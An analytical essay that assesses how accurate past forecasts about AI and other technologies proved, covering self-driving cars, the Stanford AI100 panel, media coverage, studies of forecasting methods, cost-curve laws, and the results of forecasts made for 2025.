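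Fears of losing control of AI grew to more than three times their 1980s share of AI articles. They were still rare, with 231 mentions in three decades, even though a paragraph counted if only one of three raters flagged it. Complaints that AI was making too little progress became less common. So when the Stanford panel contrasted its own findings with the fantastic predictions of the popular press, it described at least one leading newspaper poorly. (Horvitz had started the discussions that led to the Stanford project, so he had no obvious reason to defend the press.) Fast and Horvitz did not check whether any of the articles were right, though, so the optimistic ones were not necessarily wrong.

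Company announcements are a more likely source of error. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen looked at eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements or projects, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. These habits are easy to recognize in the car coverage of 2016.

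The people journalists quoted most came from the group that did nearly worst in the tally, and the person they quoted so often had the worst individual record. The study also found that reporters seldom questioned whether a product was the best solution to the problem its makers described.

Press coverage often dropped the qualifications in its sources. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* is a typical case. The Stanford panel had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat. The article kept that word, in a sentence taken from another magazine's story, but the headline replaced it with an unqualified prediction about the next generation of robots. The article also repeated the panel's forecast that self-driving would soon be commonplace, with no discussion of how soon.

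The BBC, Digital Trends and Mobility Lab each printed a firmer claim than the original. The BBC made Hawking more alarming, Digital Trends made the panel more reassuring, and Mobility Lab made Litman more pessimistic. A reader who judges forecasts by newspaper headlines will think experts were more confident, and more often wrong, than they were.

### Peter Stone reviews his own panel

Stone (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the work of the Stanford panel he had led, nearly ten years after it started writing. He gave his own opinion of each of its eight areas, without fixed scoring rules.

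He judged the forecast about work broadly accurate, since few if any jobs had disappeared and many had changed. He also thought the panel was right that entertainment would become more interactive and personal. Transport had developed more slowly than forecast, and he now considered 2040 a reasonable date for much of what the panel had projected for 2030. Progress on home robots had been so slow that his forecast for the next 15 years was much like the old one. He knew of little progress in using AI to help poor communities, which he blamed mainly on a lack of money.

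Stone said the panel had not foreseen that teaching people about AI would become as important as using AI to teach. It also had not foreseen new jobs such as writing instructions for language models, or a branch of research into how those models represent information. These are effects of general-purpose models, yet he did not revisit the panel's statement that each application needed its own system. If read as a forecast, that statement was the panel's largest underestimate, and an outside reviewer would probably have started with it.

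His review also made new judgements, and less than two years later some of them look dated.

| Stone's judgement in early 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models do not come close to fully replicating human intelligence | Disputed, and much harder to defend for work on a screen |
| AI performs surprisingly well on Olympiad mathematics | Overtaken, with gold standard in July 2025 and many open research problems solved since |
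| Most sports are beyond AI | Overtaken for distance running, where a robot beat record pace in April 2026 |
| Much of the panel's transport forecast for 2030 now fits 2040 | Open, with driverless taxis growing fast from a very small share of travel |
| The only really successful home robots are vacuum cleaners | Still true |
| Games and online tasks will fall to AI sooner than physical ones | Right so far |

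The judgements that held up were about machines in homes, while most of those that didn't were about software. Participants in the 2016 survey and the 2022 tournament made the same mistake about software. Stone's views on robots have held up better, perhaps because he is a robotics expert and knew in detail how hard it is to build a reliable robotic hand.

### Incentives, and whether promises are forecasts

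Incentives explain part of the pattern. A chief executive who says a product is two years away may attract buyers, investors and engineers now, and faces the consequences of being wrong later, if at all. Analysts sell forecasts to people who need a number to plan with and may not care much whether it is accurate. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who as a young army statistician found that the month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

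The media reward confidence too. In *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, Swedroe repeats Tetlock's observation that hedgehogs' self-assured style makes them poor forecasters but good media guests, because audiences dislike uncertainty and hardly anyone checks the predictions afterwards.

Researchers have incentives too, but these are harder to demonstrate. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, but so did 39% of predictions by non-experts, most of whom had no research career to protect. This gives little support to the popular theory that experts favor dates 15 to 25 years away because they are close enough to make their work seem important and too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Perhaps people just say 20 years when they think something is coming and don't know when.

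Defenders of the companies can object that the promises were never forecasts and so shouldn't be marked "too early". A manager may set a date he expects to miss because it makes his staff work faster. Urmson's remark about his son was partly a statement of purpose, and Ford announced a plan.

This objection has some merit, and it covers nine of the twelve company claims. Without them, only three company claims remain, one of them right, which is too few to compare with other sources. But the objection must apply to successes as well. Google's hope of reaching the market by 2020 was also a target, so if Musk's misses are excused because they were targets, one of Google's best results must be excluded too.

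The objection is also weaker for some statements than for others. Musk gave Korosec separate estimates for the technology and for the regulators, which suggests he was describing what he expected to happen. Zimmer gave a year for the end of private car ownership in big cities, an outcome he did not control. A stated target can also mislead in the same way as a forecast when the speaker knows far more than the listener. A city official deciding in 2016 whether to build a car park had little to go on except the companies' dates, whether they were meant as targets or forecasts.

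## Which kinds of reasoning did better

People in the same kind of job often argued differently. Cummings and LeCun were both researchers, but Cummings argued from what cars could not yet do, and LeCun argued from how much information each learning method gives a machine. Sorting the claims by argument rather than by source therefore tests the reasoning more directly.

### The arguments behind the claims

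*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) divides predictions about AI into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios ("if X happens, Y will follow"), plans, and general statements about the field. It also lists six methods of prediction. A causal model works forward from known causes, while a non-causal model continues a trend without explaining it. The outside view groups a case with similar past cases. The other three methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

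The last two describe the speaker more than the reasoning, and they would cover most of the claims from 2014–2016, so the table uses five kinds of argument. It leaves out Bostrom's remark about late dates and the 21 survey claims, since survey respondents mostly gave no reasons. Few speakers spelled out their reasoning, so classifying some claims took judgement. Where a claim has two possible marks, the table uses the one listed first.

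| Argument | Typical reasoning | Right | Too early | Too late | Open | Unmarkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | It works here, so it will soon work everywhere | 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Present limits | Current methods can't do it, so it won't happen soon | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Trend | It has been changing at this rate and will continue | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference class | Similar things took this long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
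| Possible in principle | Nothing rules it out, so it will come | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Claims based on a demonstration were right in only 5 of 22 settled cases, or 23%. Company leaders made ten of these claims, but that doesn't explain the poor result, because only 3 of the other 12, or 25%, were right.

Claims based on present limits were right in all six settled cases, but most of the six were easier to get right because they described the present or the next few years. The bolder claims of this kind, such as Shladover's date of 2075 and Brooks's estimate of a few hundred years, are among the four still unsettled. The other three kinds of argument have too few claims for their scores to mean much, but individual cases show how they fail.

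### From a demonstration to general use

None of the five claims that proved right promised wide use. Google's hope of reaching the market by 2020 came true. Its test cars were already driving in traffic in 2015, and the claim required only that a service exist somewhere. Hinton also started from something real, the success of deep learning at recognizing images, but he concluded that hospitals could stop training radiologists. He wrongly assumed that reading images made up nearly the whole job. Zimmer and the market analysts wrongly assumed that a car that worked in one town was almost ready for the next.

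*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that a useful thinking machine will follow. Researchers who tried the next step usually found that the number of possibilities to search grew too fast for any computer. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that AI seemed to be growing explosively when he visited MIT's laboratory in 1974. A few years later, he said, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

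Some demonstrations are a good guide to what follows. GPT-3 was an awkward research system in 2020, but someone who dismissed it as another first step would have been badly wrong, because ChatGPT was in public use two and a half years later. Software can spread faster than robotaxis because a company can copy it to a new city at almost no cost, while Waymo has to map the streets, bring in cars and hire people to clean them.

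### From present limits

Cummings told the Senate in 2016 that self-driving cars were not ready to drive without a person at the wheel, and she was right. The Stanford panel's statement that each application needed its own system was also right for 2016, but wrong if the panel meant it to hold until 2030. Its premise that every new task would need its own set of labelled examples turned out to be false.

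A much older example is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He argued that AI kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. He also thought that the programs of the day could not handle context or ambiguous language. Muehlhauser and Armstrong et al. both judge that he was largely right, and for the right reasons. But Dreyfus mistook the limits of hand-written rules, which he had identified correctly, for limits of digital computers. He wrote that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital ones.

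Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a more careful claim in 1961. He suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks run as software on digital chips. Shannon tied the limit to a particular computer design and said what might remove it, so a reader would have known what to watch for. Ng was similarly specific in 2016 about the need for labelled data.

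The perfect score in the table probably wouldn't last over longer periods. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change.

### Trends and past cases

The best example of extending a trend comes from before 2014. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The extended line reached the world champion's level in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, according to *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020).

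Coulom's ten-year guess for Go was more informal, but it also assumed that programs would keep improving at about the pace he had seen. That assumption failed when DeepMind used a different method. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between progress by "grind" and progress by "insight". Grind means applying more work and money to a known method, and people can often predict it well. Insight requires an unexpected idea, so its date is much harder to predict. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Chess programs had improved mostly through grind, as faster machines searched more moves, while Go needed an insight about how to judge a position.

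A trend can also continue in one area and reverse in another. White House economists expected AI to keep reducing demand for less skilled workers because computers had done so. They assumed AI would take over the same sort of work as earlier software, but language models turned out to be most useful for text and code. Musk's 2014 warning about danger within ten years is the weakest of the three trend claims in the table, because he wrote that AI was improving at a pace "close to exponential" without saying what he was measuring.

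Litman used earlier vehicle technologies as a reference class, such as airbags, which took about 25 years to spread, and automatic transmissions, which took about 50. From such cases, he correctly predicted when the first benefits of self-driving would appear. IHS seems to have used the same class when it predicted that private buyers would adopt self-driving first and that cars without controls would appear only around 2030. That date was too late for taxis. The premise that self-driving would spread like other car features, as an option on the cars people buy, was wrong. A single taxi can serve dozens of people a day, so blind passengers did not have to wait for households to replace their cars. Reducing congestion does depend on replacing most of the cars on the road, so Litman's later dates for that benefit may still prove right.

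Choosing the class is the hard part. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, had long experience turning complicated problems into formal steps that a machine could follow. Armstrong and colleagues think the organizers assumed that language and abstract thought were problems of the same kind. In 1965 the organizers' plan would have looked more reliable than Dreyfus's criticism, because they were the experts and he was an outsider, but it turned out to be far less accurate.

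### What is possible in principle

LeCun correctly argued that most learning would have to come from unlabelled data. His argument was about what is possible in principle, and he did not predict when this would happen.

Such an argument becomes less reliable when someone adds a date to it. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that once a machine had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending many times as much could produce one with that of a baby, and spending a little more could produce "the baby Newton". He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He wrongly assumed that because brains exist, engineers would soon know how to build something equivalent. A year earlier, Shannon had pointed out that a computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe in exact detail, but that nobody could describe the brain that way.

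At the same 1961 discussion, Marvin Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, answered, "how long do we have to wait?" Arguments that a machine could eventually do something don't help predict how soon it will, but they can still be a good reason to prepare for it, which is how Bostrom and Russell used them.

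### Studies of other technology forecasts

Several studies have marked much larger sets of forecasts, but with very different rules.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction" to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "good" or better and were counted as accurate. The best-rated included business computers and satellite television. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

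Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. If that means they gave each a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. He also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so there is no expert baseline.

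Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as correct if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a significant difference.

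*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, in 16 documents from the 1960s onwards. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The study extracted 769 forecasts, found outcomes for 435 and used 423 in its statistical tests. About 35% of the 435 succeeded.

| Method | Succeeded | Share |
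|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numbers | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends described in words | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

A random guess would have succeeded about 21% of the time. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but expert forecasts succeeded less often than a guess would have. The statistical test could show only that a method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method that was not significantly worse was not necessarily better. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, and all the trends described in words came from one NASA report. The comparison of methods is therefore partly a comparison of different documents and subjects, which makes it weaker evidence for preferring trends to expert opinion than the percentages suggest.

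The two studies differ on whether longer forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that long forecasts did much worse, while Mullins found success rates of 33–36% whether a forecast looked 10 years ahead or more than 20. Mullins's sample had no short forecasts, so it could not show whether accuracy drops once forecasts extend past the first ten years. The allowed margin of error also grows with the length of the forecast, which helps to hide any later decline. A 30-year forecast counts as correct if the event happens anywhere in an 18-year window. But neither explanation accounts for the gap between the 37% success rate Mullins reports for long-term technology forecasts alone and the 14% from Fye and colleagues.

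Both studies found that forecasts were too early about as often as too late, which seems to conflict with the AI claims, where too-early misses far outnumber the rest. In the later study, at least, the difference arises partly because Mullins could measure an error in years only for the 236 events that had happened. The average therefore leaves out forecasts of events that never came, many of which were too early.

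### How lenient marking raises the score

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts, allowing partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. They gave 81% of the forecasts at least half credit and judged that 89% pointed to a promising area of research.

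By that last standard, Musk's 2015 promise of complete autonomy within two years would count as right, because self-driving was a busy and promising field in 2017. Even the strictest of the three standards was generous, because a technology met it if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, or if anyone sold the technology or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". Their list includes some nearly opposite forecasts, such as that electromagnetic guns would fly on a gunship and that they would not be available on any ground or air platform.

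Under the 30% rule, Urmson's promise about his son would also pass if judged by what happened in a suburb of Phoenix. He allowed 4.5 years and it took 5.6, within the limit of 5.85. Musk's two-year promise fails under that rule too.

These studies agree more about which subjects are easier to forecast than about how accurate forecasts are overall. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication accurate, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found that computer, autonomous and robotic technologies were easier to forecast, but could not explain why.

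The AI claims fit the slow progress in physical technologies, but forecasters in 2016 did worst on language, code and mathematics, which are all information technology. This may be because the studies start from a list of predictions and check whether each came true, so a technology that nobody predicted doesn't lower the score. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their work. A similar study of AI forecasts from 2016 could score them all highly even though they missed ChatGPT.

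### Extending cost curves

Falling costs give trend forecasts their best evidence, because the records are long and the measure is clear. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues used data on 62 technologies. They repeatedly pretended to be at some past date, fitted several formulas to the data up to then and checked the forecasts against what followed. Two formulas did best:

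Wright's law: cost = a × (total units ever made)^(−b)

Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−mt)

Here t is time, and a, b and m are numbers fitted to each technology. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage every time total production doubles. If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but when production grows at a steady rate the two give almost the same forecast.

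In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues tested such formulas against experts by comparing earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with costs in 2019. The formulas' forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges were more likely to include the actual cost. Nearly all the forecasts from both groups underestimated progress. The experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030, which suggests they were still overconfident. One of the researchers, Laura Diaz Anadon, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they had studied only one period and a group of related technologies.

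Experts may avoid predicting steep trends for fear of sounding foolish. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in prices in ten years, even though solar prices had fallen that much. But he also warned that prices could stop falling, and solar prices rose in early 2021 when a key material became scarce.

Other trends have stopped without warning. The economist John Kay argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than happened, and would have underestimated change only in electronics. Albright's high score for computers may therefore partly reflect luck in the choice of field, since nobody knew for certain in 1967 which trend would last.

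Luu blames Kurzweil's poor record on extending trends that were not in the data. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life spans were growing by almost half a year annually, and would grow by more than a year annually within a decade. They were actually growing by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth was steady or slowing. Kurzweil also expected computers to improve ever faster, though chip engineers already knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. The forecasters who did better in Luu's comparison mostly understood what was driving a trend. The exception was the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100% by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

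### Whether past hype was a reason to discount new claims

In September 2016 Muehlhauser examined the common argument that because AI has been overhyped repeatedly, current forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. He read several histories of the field and traced many famous predictions to their sources.

He found less repetition than the argument assumes. Hopes of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. Some were worth the money, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Some famous examples of hype were also doubtful. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it.

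However, in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and another 32% expected it within 20 to 50 years. Both groups were too optimistic. But Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from the main collection of individual forecasts, because about 70% of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people one blogger had interviewed.

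His study weakened the case for discounting forecasts automatically. That was good advice for software, because the 2016 survey's dates for essays, code and mathematics were already too late, and discounting them further would have made them worse. Discounting worked well for cars, where doubling the wait predicted by the more cautious companies came fairly close. The car forecasts don't count against his study, which was about human-level AI, but they show that a discount has to depend on the field and on who is making the forecast. The White House council relied on past failures when it called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, which now looks overconfident.

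Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the early optimists. He thought he might have if he had studied for less than 15 hours and talked mostly with people like Minsky, but that 40 hours of study would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's view. He admitted that he couldn't know, because he already knew how the next 50 years had gone.

### Forecasts made for 2025

We can check whether these lessons still apply against two recent sets of forecasts. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast how far AI would progress by the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

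| Measure | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
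| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | Too high |

The Cybench forecasts went wrong partly because people did not extend the trend. Some expected the test to be hard, and others thought companies would hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. Many revenue forecasts did extend a trend, assuming that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but growth sped up to about 4.8 times. They also started from an outdated figure, though even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

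On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasters expected scores to keep climbing towards the maximum, but progress slowed. Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty questions explained this. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI later found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, so the highest achievable score may have been lower than it looked.

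Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the medians had a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Respondents had no long series of past ratings to extrapolate from.

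*AI 2027*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

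The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and averaging all 15 separately gives 75%. The grade for coding time horizons depends even more on which forecast one compares progress with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade. AI Futures Project also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but it was grading its own work and admitted that some of the descriptions were already true when it published them.

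Its forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research was too high, mainly because the starting estimate was too high. A randomized trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The survey's revenue forecast, by contrast, started from a figure that was too low.

Trend forecasts in 2025 did best on tests with a clear score that still had room to rise, and all of them extended only about a year ahead. Coulom and the White House economists were looking ten years ahead, which left much more time for a new method to break the trend.
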